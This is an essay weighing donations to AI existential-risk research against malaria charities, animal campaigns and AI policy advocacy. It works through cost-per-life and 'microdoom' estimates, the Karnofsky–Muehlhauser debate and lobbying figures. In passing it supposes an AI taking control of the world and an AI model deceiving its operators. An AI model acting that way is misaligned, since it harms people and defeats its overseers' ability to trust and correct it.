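3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million. This figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At that value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
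4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a more typical value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

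The weakest input is the estimate of the package's effect. To defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar, and it may be, but no measurement supports the estimate. At 0.05 percentage points, the benefit on their cautious figures would be $323 billion, which is less than the cost.

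They also think that a government following this test would remove almost as much existential risk as a longtermist one, because the best measures pass the test and each further measure removes less risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halve the first chance and early detection halves the second, either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

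### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

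In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk from AI, which arrives at the end of a period of some years. More safety spending means less to consume now but a better chance of being alive afterwards. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person per year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so on these figures it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

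Effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises, so the full model needs a formula for the risk. Jones's baseline assumptions are that the risk is 1% with no spending, that money can remove at most half of it, and that one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In other words,

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ᴳ

where G is total spending measured in years of GDP. The danger arrives in ten years, and future generations count for nothing. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9%.

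Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average best share was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of runs it was at least 1%. In 33% of runs, the best amount was zero. According to Jones, spending nothing is best when

share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years until the danger × willingness to pay < 1

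Willingness to pay is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the removable risk. At baseline it is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product falls to 0.6 and the best policy is to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best if the initial risk is 0.1%.

The large shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $100,000 per point. The model appears to compare the value of life with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If all ten years count, the product of 3 becomes 0.3, and the best amount to spend at baseline is zero.

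Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 8.3% share that Jones finds for a 0.5% risk would apply to a 5% risk, and the risk would have to exceed about 2% for any spending to be worthwhile. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers with median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so his conclusion that the United States spends too little may well be right. But it holds only if the risk is higher than his baseline or there are cheaper ways of reducing it. The simpler 1.8% estimate also becomes a total for the decade, or about 0.18% of GDP a year, which is still more than $50 billion annually.

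Jones stood by his results in January 2026, telling Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a separate model, in which a planner acting for all humankind would pay a great deal to lower even a small risk of extinction. If the planner could not eliminate the risk, it might be better not to build the most advanced AI at all. However, a donor cannot infer from the planner's willingness to pay how much her money would reduce the risk.

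### Why a donor faces a harder test

A US agency compares a safety measure with other ways of protecting Americans, so a measure that saves a life for $3 million looks cheap next to many transport and environmental rules. But a donor can give abroad, where the same $3 million would save about 600 children.

Readers of Jones noticed this quickly. An October 2025 forum post by Impatient_Longtermist, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are factors of ten), summarises the paper. One commenter on the post pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell save lives for about $5,000 each. Jones values a life at $10 million, which is 2,000 times as much. Another commenter asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys.

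Jones's baseline gives an answer to that question, and it doesn't depend on how the model counts lost consumption. As Jones says in slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. US GDP was about $29 trillion when he wrote the paper. The calculation for a donor who counts everyone in the world equally is

- 0.25% of 8.2 billion people = 20.5 million lives
- $29 trillion ÷ 20.5 million = about $1.4 million per life

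With the more recent GDP figure of $31 trillion, the cost per life is about $1.5 million instead of $1.4 million. Both figures are far below $10 million, so a government that valued foreigners' lives as highly as its own citizens' would approve. A government that counted only 330 million Americans would be paying about $35 million per life and would refuse. For the donor, $1.4 million is about 280 times the price of saving a life through a benchmark charity.

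All of these figures depend on assumptions. Nobody knows how much of the risk a year's GDP would remove. Jones chose a quarter as a round number, and in his simulations he let the share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes vary from 0% to 99%. If the initial risk is 10% instead of 1% and everything else stays the same, the cost per life falls to about $140,000, which is still 28 times the benchmark.

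Shulman and Thornley's package looks much better on the same test but also falls short. Cutting the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 percentage points, each life would cost $16,000 to save, about three times the benchmark.

AI research may be the cheap part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. To match a benchmark of $5,000 per life, that money would have to save 2 million lives, which means lowering the risk by 0.04 percentage points. This is less than a tenth of the reduction they expect from the whole package. They don't say how much of that reduction would come from AI work, but if it is at least a tenth, the AI spending beats the benchmark on their numbers.

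### The break-even price of a microdoom

To compare AI research with a benchmark charity directly, a donor needs a price for a fixed amount of risk reduction. The usual unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. If such a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, one microdoom saves 8,200 lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, a benchmark charity would save the same number for

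8,200 × $5,000 = $41 million

So on this view, research must cost less than about $41 million per microdoom. On Jones's baseline, a year's GDP buys 2,500 microdooms at $11.6 billion each. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious inputs imply $100 million each, which is also too high, but using Ord's 10% risk from AI would lower that to $1 million.

The bar depends on the cost of saving a life. It falls to about $34 million at $4,100 per death averted, the cost GiveWell expects for its Congo grant. The other figures in the table come from GiveWell's averages for 2022–2024 and from a grant that GiveWell (2021) uses to show how much costs vary.

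| Benchmark | Cost per life saved | Break-even price of a microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements, average | $3,500 | $29 million |
| Congo nets, 2026 | $4,100 | $34 million |
| Round figure | $5,000 | $41 million |
| Against Malaria Foundation, average | $5,500 | $45 million |
| Malaria medicine in Togo, 2024 | $6,500 | $53 million |

At $4,100 per life, the donor's $10,000 has to lower the probability of catastrophe by about one in 3.4 billion. GiveWell expects its programmes to become less cost-effective over time, which would raise the cost per life and make the bar easier for AI research to clear.

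Two other adjustments lower the $34 million bar. The first is to count years of life instead of lives. The benchmark charities mostly save small children, whereas a catastrophe would kill people of every age. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that preventing one would save about 44 years of life per American. If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years, the bar drops to about $25 million.

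The calculation also assumes that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, but an AI might take control and leave people alive. If only half of these catastrophes kill everyone, a microdoom saves 4,100 lives and the $34 million bar drops to about $17 million, not counting what the survivors would lose.

### The first dollars in a small field

Jones's formula describes spending on the scale of a whole economy, so a donor can object that it is a poor guide to the effect of a gift to a small nonprofit. On his curve, the first dollar does only about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar in the first year's GDP. The first microdoom still costs $8.4 billion, about 200 times too much if the standard is $5,000 per life. But the curve has this shape because Jones chose a convenient function. In most fields, people try the most promising ideas first, so the first few hundred researchers may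 achieve far more per person than the next few million would.

Shulman and Thornley expect returns to diminish this steeply. They put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year and conclude that there is a lot of "low-hanging fruit". The spending figure is Ord's estimate for 2020, so it is a poor guide to how many easy opportunities remain.

The shape of the curve can reverse the answer even if Jones is right about where it ends. Suppose the field has spent $1 billion so far, and raising the total to $29 trillion would remove the same 0.25 percentage points of risk, with each doubling removing an equal amount. That increase takes about 15 doublings, so each would remove about 170 microdooms. The next $1 billion would be the first doubling, at a cost of about $6 million per microdoom, well below the bar.

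Under this curve, the advantage shrinks as the field spends more. If it has already spent $10 billion, the next billion buys microdooms for about $43 million each, close to the $41 million bar. After $20 billion, each costs about $84 million, and the nets are clearly the better buy.

These calculations assume that early spending helps, which one commenter on the forum post doubted. Many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making the danger worse, and the commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. A small field avoids the waste that comes with a sudden, large increase in funding, but its first projects can still do harm.

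To meet the $41 million threshold, $1 billion of research must avert about 24 microdooms. That is about 1/400 of the risk from AI if the risk is 1%, or 1/4,000 if it is 10%. A donor who believes that research can do this, and that her gift adds to the research, can prefer it to nets without counting people not yet born.

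## The case for charities with measured results

A donor can accept that $1 billion of research might avert 24 microdooms and still fund malaria nets instead, because nobody could ever tell her whether the research had worked. Donors who prefer charities with measured results may agree that AI is dangerous, but they think that most plans go wrong somewhere and that people correct only the mistakes they can see. A survey will show if a health charity's staff skip half the villages, whereas a research nonprofit with able staff and loyal donors can spend years on an idea that leads nowhere without anyone being forced to notice.

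### How GiveWell gets a cost per life

Malaria Consortium gives children under five a course of antimalarial medicine in each month of the season when malaria spreads most. GiveWell (2024) explains how $3,000 of a grant for Nigeria saves one life:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Monthly courses of medicine, at $1.37 each | 2,189 |
| Children covered for a whole season, at 4.4 courses each | 498 |
| Yearly malaria deaths expected without the medicine, among these children and older ones nearby | 4.1 |
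| Deaths that would fall in the malaria season, about 70% | 2.9 |
| Deaths that the medicine prevents, 46% of those | 1.3 |
| Lives saved after allowing for other funders, who move some money elsewhere | 1.0 |

Some of these inputs come from good evidence. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) relies on a pooled analysis of trials in which the medicine cut malaria cases by 75%. Malaria Consortium also runs surveys after each season to find out what share of children received the medicine, which averaged 92% in Burkina Faso and 78% in Nigeria.

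Other inputs are closer to guesses. Records of causes of death are unreliable where malaria is common, so GiveWell takes death rates from a global model. It then assumes that for every death malaria causes directly, malaria contributes to another 0.75 deaths from other causes. For Burkina Faso, GiveWell's best guess is that malaria kills 0.67% of unprotected young children a year, but its staff see only an even chance that the true figure lies between 0.31% and 0.95%. Over that range, the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness runs from 8 to 25 times that of giving poor people cash, with a best guess of 18. The estimate of what other funders would have done is about as uncertain. GiveWell also needs a way to compare saving lives with raising incomes, which no trial could supply, and it counts the death of a young child as 116 times as important as doubling one person's consumption for a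 year.

The most worrying evidence is a large study of real campaigns, which found that cases fell by only about 25% to 55%. GiveWell trusts the trials more but doesn't know why the results differ. If 25% is right, the cost per life saved roughly triples, and $10,000 spent in Nigeria saves about one child instead of three. That would be a serious error, but estimates of the price of a microdoom differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

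GiveWell has also begun to check its predictions, after admitting in its malaria report that it had paid too little attention to this. It found that New Incentives, the vaccination charity, was about twice as cost-effective as it had first estimated. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that Fortify Health, which adds iron to flour in India, had increased its production 30-fold while spending much less than its budget. GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million and looked into why it had underestimated the original grant. According to GiveWell, new research also shows that the cash programme of the charity GiveDirectly does three to four times as much good as it had thought. All three programmes did better than GiveWell expected, but a few cases cannot show that most will. They do show that estimates for well-studied programmes can be wrong by a factor of two to four, and that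 checking can reveal such errors.

Outsiders can also check the work. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) credits the Happier Lives Institute, a much smaller evaluator, with finding problems in GiveWell's analysis of deworming.

Finally, GiveWell tries to establish what extra donations would achieve. In its invented example, the first $1 million of nets goes where malaria is worst and saves lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million goes to safer areas and saves them at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million is spent pays $8,000 per life. GiveWell sets a bar and tries to fund everything it finds above it. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that the bar fell this year from 8 times its benchmark to 6, so the last dollar now does less good. GiveWell also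 promises to tell donors if it reaches a point where their money would do more good elsewhere.

Some programmes GiveWell funds have weaker evidence than malaria medicine does. In 2025, GiveWell directed 71% of its funds to programmes outside its four top charities (GiveWell, 2026). A donor who cares most about confidence in the result should choose the top charities or the fund that supports them.

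### Karnofsky's objections to the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky took AI seriously before he was willing to fund work on it. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give, and he explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

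The institute hoped to make AI friendly by working out a theory of "Friendliness" before anyone built a machine far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky thought the theory would probably fail. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched on such a machine, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. The programmers might choose the wrong values, write the right ones down incorrectly, or give the AI a false picture of the world, and the institute itself said a small error would be fatal. His more fundamental objection was that nobody could test the theory before everything depended on it.

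Karnofsky also thought AI would be safer built as a tool than as an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent works out the best action and carries it out. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do the same, and researchers could then use it to study how to make agents safe. He thought the institute ignored this option and encouraged people to build agents. He wrote that its work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, but that any effect it did have would be to increase that risk.

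Some supporters told Karnofsky that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He replied that a programmer that reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so security measures would be more useful.

His remaining objection was that the theory depended on AI leaping suddenly from narrow to general abilities. If progress came in steps, he argued, the tools available by then would transform the problem before the dangerous machine arrived. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He also had ordinary doubts about how soon such an AI would come and whether it would attack people, but said he would have found the case strong if those had been his only doubts.

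Karnofsky would have been wary of this organisation even if he had fully shared its mission. He had read most of what it published and never found a clear answer to his objections. Few impressive people endorsed its specific claims. It set hardly any goals that it could visibly miss. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had not achieved what he would expect of such people. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI. Someone also stole $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

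Supporters often told Karnofsky that with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success would justify a gift. He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's own leaders rejected the argument. He thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause, but he denied that donors who care about a cause should fund a group just because it is the only one working on it. They could instead put their money in a donor-advised fund, which holds gifts until the donor recommends a charity, and announce that it was for reducing existential risk. This would encourage the institute to improve and other people to start better groups.

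### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that the institute had been badly run in the past and that its arguments were often unclear. It was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its accounts. He wrote that the staff had spent their time building a movement because, until recently, they had lacked both the money and the people for a proper research team.

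Muehlhauser did not concede the argument about AI. He argued that tools have hidden dangers, and that people have strong commercial reasons to turn them into agents. Even if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent that destroys the world. Either way, humanity would need specialists who understood the whole problem, and the institute wanted to employ them. The need for their work did not depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, because machines would eventually do most tasks and might not do them as people wish. He also denied relying on tiny probabilities, since he thought the chance of a large impact was not tiny. He argued against withholding money because the institute would be easier to reform than to replace, and reform cost money.

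Karnofsky answered that a broad mission made the institute harder to judge, so donors should demand more from it. He also pointed out that Muehlhauser had explained how good it would be to solve the AI problem but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. Muehlhauser compared the institute with other groups working on existential risk, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for money. Karnofsky traced this difference to a deep disagreement about speculative estimates of expected value, which he thought a donor should shrink towards what is normal for a charity.

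One commenter asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would pass his test, and how likely one was to appear within ten years if donors withheld their money. This is a fair challenge to anyone waiting for better evidence, because money held in a donor-advised fund pays for no research, and if no better group forms, the donor has delayed giving for several years without gaining a better option.

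### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and considered AI risk an outstanding cause for philanthropy. He describes the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that every important subject has experts, and that if they didn't endorse the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and found that many of their colleagues had not thought about the matter or were afraid of looking silly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Instead, the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms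 weak. None of them used his distinction between tools and agents. He also learned more about the methods behind modern AI, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools and to make it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers.

He also became less strict about requiring feedback. He had believed that people achieve very little without trying things, seeing what happens and adjusting. But when he and his colleagues looked at 100 claimed philanthropic successes, many had gone much as their funders planned, with less feedback than he expected. He was also impressed by research centres such as Bell Labs, and by thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, who reached advanced moral views mainly by reasoning.

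This is weaker evidence than Karnofsky's change of mind about the experts. Historians tend to write about the plans that worked, and Karnofsky admits that he kept no good records of what he read. He doubted, though, that luck could explain so many successes at a few large foundations.

Open Philanthropy helped fund a research competition on AI risk run by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, and paid for a survey of the field. It also began to support the growth of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible. Much of the early work on AI risk had come from this movement. Open Philanthropy (2017) reports that in 2016 it recommended over $100 million in grants across all its causes, not counting GiveWell's top charities.

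Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and now works at the AI company Anthropic, in which he has a financial interest. Donors should bear that in mind when reading what he writes about AI today, but he gave his 2016 reasons before the company existed.

He never abandoned the argument for charities with measured results. In the same 2016 document he says that effective altruists still give feedback too little weight, and that people with little time to investigate can reasonably choose GiveWell's top charities over more speculative work. He rejects the claim that this choice is irrational for anyone who cares about future generations. His change of mind is therefore more useful as evidence to a foundation with its own researchers than to a donor with $10,000 and only a weekend to investigate.

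### What still applies to a small nonprofit

Karnofsky's technical objections are the most out of date. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, so powerful AI did not remain a tool. Researchers can run experiments on working systems and no longer have to rely on untested theory. The survey that Jones cites shows that many AI researchers now take the danger seriously. Karnofsky was more accurate in expecting AI to improve step by step, with many useful systems along the way.

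His doubts about the organisation apply to any young nonprofit, whatever it says about AI. A donor can ask what it promised to do last year and whether it did it, what result would make its staff drop a project, how much of the budget goes to the stated mission, and who checks the accounts. She can also ask whether its work might make AI more dangerous. Experiments quickly show researchers whether a method works on current models, but not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. No counterpart to GiveWell answers these questions for AI research, so she has to answer them herself or trust someone else's judgement.

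Karnofsky's warning that people judge unknown charities by the ones they have heard of is still useful. Well-known charities tend to be the ones that succeeded, so people expect too much of an unknown one.

### Who holds the view now

GiveWell is the best-known defender of measured results, and others rely on its work. The Life You Can Save, which the philosopher Peter Singer founded, promotes the *Malaria Consortium* programme based on GiveWell's analysis. Even Coefficient Giving, which is rapidly increasing its spending on AI, values feedback. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that GiveWell's work has stronger feedback loops than many other areas Coefficient Giving funds.

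Two of its leaders disagree about whether to give extra weight to safer, better-evidenced grants. Alexander Berger regards such grants as a modestly valuable way to spread bets across different views of the world. Otis Reid thinks the estimates of cost-effectiveness already take this into account. A donor who has lowered her estimate for AI research because the evidence is poor counts the same doubt twice if she then prefers malaria medicine because its evidence is better. Berger's view makes more sense if she doesn't trust her own estimates, which is likely when they span a factor of 10,000.

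*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), a forum post, advises people who give thousands of dollars a year to stay with GiveWell. At 6 times the benchmark, GiveWell's programmes are still among the best an ordinary donor can find. The post's author works in global health funding and discloses a conflict of interest.

### Animal charities

Instead of AI research or the malaria charities, a donor who thinks that animal suffering matters could support campaigns against cages for laying hens. Suppose $10,000 of campaigning gets 10,000 hens out of cages for a year. At $4,000 per life, the same money would save 2.5 children through Malaria Consortium, or about 150 years of life if each child lives another 60 years. The campaign does more good if a year outside a cage is worth more to a hen than about five and a half days of life are to a child.

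The donor can check whether a company has kept its promise to stop using cages for hens, though it is harder to know whether a charity's campaign was the reason. Animal charities can therefore offer some of the feedback that AI research lacks, but choosing one still requires a large judgement about how to weigh hens against children, which no survey can settle.

### What AI progress does to the value of a health donation

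Rapid progress in AI could also change the value of later gifts to global health. Coefficient Giving expects that AI, if handled safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for such gifts. It gives this as a secondary reason for spending its health money sooner. A small donor makes a similar argument in *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, reasoning that if superintelligence goes badly, the donor won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need much help. A commenter replied that AI might instead make human labour nearly worthless and leave wealth with those who already have it. In that case, poor people could need more help later.

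The prospect of transformative AI most weakens the case for programmes whose benefits arrive slowly. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* reports that GiveWell at the time discounted future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for events that might upend its estimates. By the post's calculation, a 50% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040 implies a discount of about 3.8% a year for AI alone. Raising the total rate to 7% would cut the estimated value of deworming, which is supposed to raise children's earnings as adults, by about 45%.

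Saving lives is less exposed to what AI does, because the gift prevents a child's death within a year or two. One reply to the post notes that AI could make a saved life more valuable if it brings better health or a much longer life. Extinction would make a saved life less valuable, but a moderate risk of it changes little. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. A child who would otherwise live another 60 years can then expect 55, so saving that child is worth about 8% less, whereas the value of research rises in proportion to the risk.

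Funders have only begun to study these effects. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Mousa (2026) invited proposals for research and practical projects on how advanced AI could affect people's health and incomes. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on this work.

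## The case for funding advocacy instead of research

Some donors accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but would fund advocacy instead of research to prevent one. Advocacy includes lobbying legislators, organising protests and letter-writing campaigns, and helping candidates win elections. These donors think research may come too late, and that companies can ignore it even if it succeeds.

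### Dickens's case for a halt

The donor Michael Dickens had long favoured animal charities and research into which causes matter most. In 2024 he turned to AI policy because he did not expect researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend, in time. Progress had been slow, and experts could not agree on which approach was promising. He had also become more hopeful about policy because SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, had won wide support that year, although the governor vetoed it.

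In Dickens's rough model, a gift to research makes a difference only if the field would otherwise have spent slightly too little to solve alignment, just as a vote decides an election only if the other votes are tied. His middle guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the field would spend $1 billion. Both guesses could be wrong by a large factor, so the chance that a gift makes the difference is small but not negligible. On these inputs, a dollar for policy did about three times as much good as a dollar for research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it did over 1,000 times as much. Research did more good than policy if there was close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help.

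Dickens chose policy before he built the model, and he made up the inputs, so the factor of three is not evidence for his choice. The model is more useful for showing what the choice depends on. In the model, research has value only if it solves the whole alignment problem. But a method that catches some dangerous behaviour could lower the risk without solving alignment, and a donor who expects that kind of progress has less reason to switch to advocacy.

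By 2025 Dickens wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He doesn't expect to get one, but every other plan looks worse to him. A ban would give researchers more time and delay dangers that remain even if AI does what its makers intend, such as a ruler using it to seize power. He supports weaker rules as steps towards a ban, though he doubts anyone knows how to write rules that would prevent extinction on their own.

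That year he decided to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns to Congress. He had found fairly good evidence that nationwide protests help their cause, but none on protests as small as PauseAI's.

### Why research may need a law behind it

Other donors reach the same conclusion without being pessimistic about research. Suppose researchers invent a test that reliably shows when an AI model is deceiving its operators, and that running it delays each new model by three months. A cautious company might use the test, but a rival trying to catch up might not. A law could require every company to use it, and the delay would give researchers time to work on unsolved problems.

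This argument applies best to expensive precautions that customers don't notice. Companies already have a commercial reason to adopt research that makes their products more reliable.

Supporters of funding advocacy add that big funders neglect lobbying. Most US research nonprofits are 501(c)(3) organisations, which can receive tax-deductible gifts but may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. Private foundations face extra paperwork if they fund a 501(c)(4), and most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes cannot fund one at all. Coefficient Giving can, and in 2024 it gave $3 million to the 501(c)(4) Americans for Responsible Innovation, but it is cautious about political work because it worries about its reputation. An individual donor has none of these constraints.

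### Checking the $100 million and the $310,000

Advocates often compare the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they describe as the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4). The ratio is over 300 to 1, but neither figure is quite the right one for this comparison.

The larger figure is similar to one in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), which reports that 11 big technology companies spent over $105 million that year on federal lobbying on all subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million. That total includes the whole fee when a client also lobbied on other subjects, and it excludes companies' in-house lobbyists.

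Not all of the money was spent opposing regulation, either. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists over $1 million, partly to defend copyright against AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, and AI safety standards were among the main subjects it lobbied on. Still, corporate interests clearly dominate AI lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, and 91 of the 100 organisations that hired the most of them were companies or trade groups.

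The $310,000 may not be the most that any safety group spends. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for a single quarter. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, puts the group's total at $2.81 million since April 2024, or about $1.4 million a year. If that total double-counts the $980,000 the group paid to outside firms, the figure is closer to $0.9 million a year. Some donors might not count it as a safety group, since Legis1 places it between the industry and the people who warn of extinction. Encode AI (2025), a smaller group, reported $50,000 for the second quarter of 2025. At these rates, the three groups together spend $1.4 million to $1.9 million a year, which lowers the ratio to between roughly 55 to 1 and 75 to 1. Including other safety groups would lower it further.

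The gap is much smaller in election spending. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a (c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety and received $20 million from Anthropic. On the other side are super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation, claimed $125 million in February, and Meta was putting $65 million into super PACs of its own. The industry's advantage is perhaps two or three to one, so a donor who wants to fund something neglected should look at lobbying first.

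### The tax example

A donor who gives to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group gives up the tax deduction. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research nonprofit in 2026. Under new federal rules, the first $25,000 of the gift (0.5% of income) is not deductible. The remaining $975,000 saves $341,250 in tax at 35%, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could instead give that $658,750 to a lobbying group. Lobbying is then the better choice if a dollar of it does more than 1.52 times as much good as a dollar of research.

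For most people the hurdle is lower. The last row of the table shows a donor who itemises deductions and has a 24% marginal tax rate.

| Income | Gift to a 501(c)(3) | Tax saved | Real cost | How many times as much good a (c)(4) dollar must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 |
| $3 million | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 1.00 |
| $150,000 | $10,000 | $2,220 | $7,780 | 1.29 |

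Many Americans, including some with six-figure incomes, take the standard deduction instead of itemising, according to a reply to a commenter in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025). They get little or no tax benefit from giving to a (c)(3), so the hurdle for them is close to 1. State taxes can raise the hurdle, and giving shares that have risen in value also changes the calculation. Money already in a donor-advised fund generally cannot go to a (c)(4).

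Dickens objects that the choice between research and advocacy matters more than tax status. PauseAI US is a (c)(3). So are Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now campaigns for a halt. A donor can therefore support protests, public campaigns and some lobbying and still take the deduction. Dickens thinks most of these groups are short of money too, because big funders dislike advocacy about extinction whatever its legal form. Eevee prefers (c)(4)s because foundations can more easily fill a (c)(3)'s funding gap. This reason holds only if foundations are willing to fill the gap, and Dickens thinks most are not.

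### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tried for about two years to persuade Congress to license the most advanced AI models and have independent auditors test them. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Legis1 reports that the center spent $74,165 on lobbying in the second quarter of that year.

Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides, ran eight briefings and publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. In three cases an office accepted their changes to a draft bill, and one of those changes gave a safety office more power. Congress did not adopt the licensing system, and former staff concede they don't really know how much difference the work made.

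They blame the closure partly on funders who set a higher bar for advocacy than for research. They roughly estimate that 2.5% of spending on AI safety goes to direct advocacy, though they think the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. They also admit that the centre hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and never settled on a clear direction, which contributed to two founding members leaving early.

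If funders turned the centre down because they avoid lobbying in general, a small donor could have kept useful work going. But if they did so because of problems they knew about, the donor would have been funding something that better-informed people had rejected. Both situations look like a funding gap from outside, so a donor considering a similar group should ask who has declined to fund it and why.

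### State laws and who deserves the credit

New York, California and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the first two laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the audit requirement in Illinois.

| Law | In effect from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
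| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

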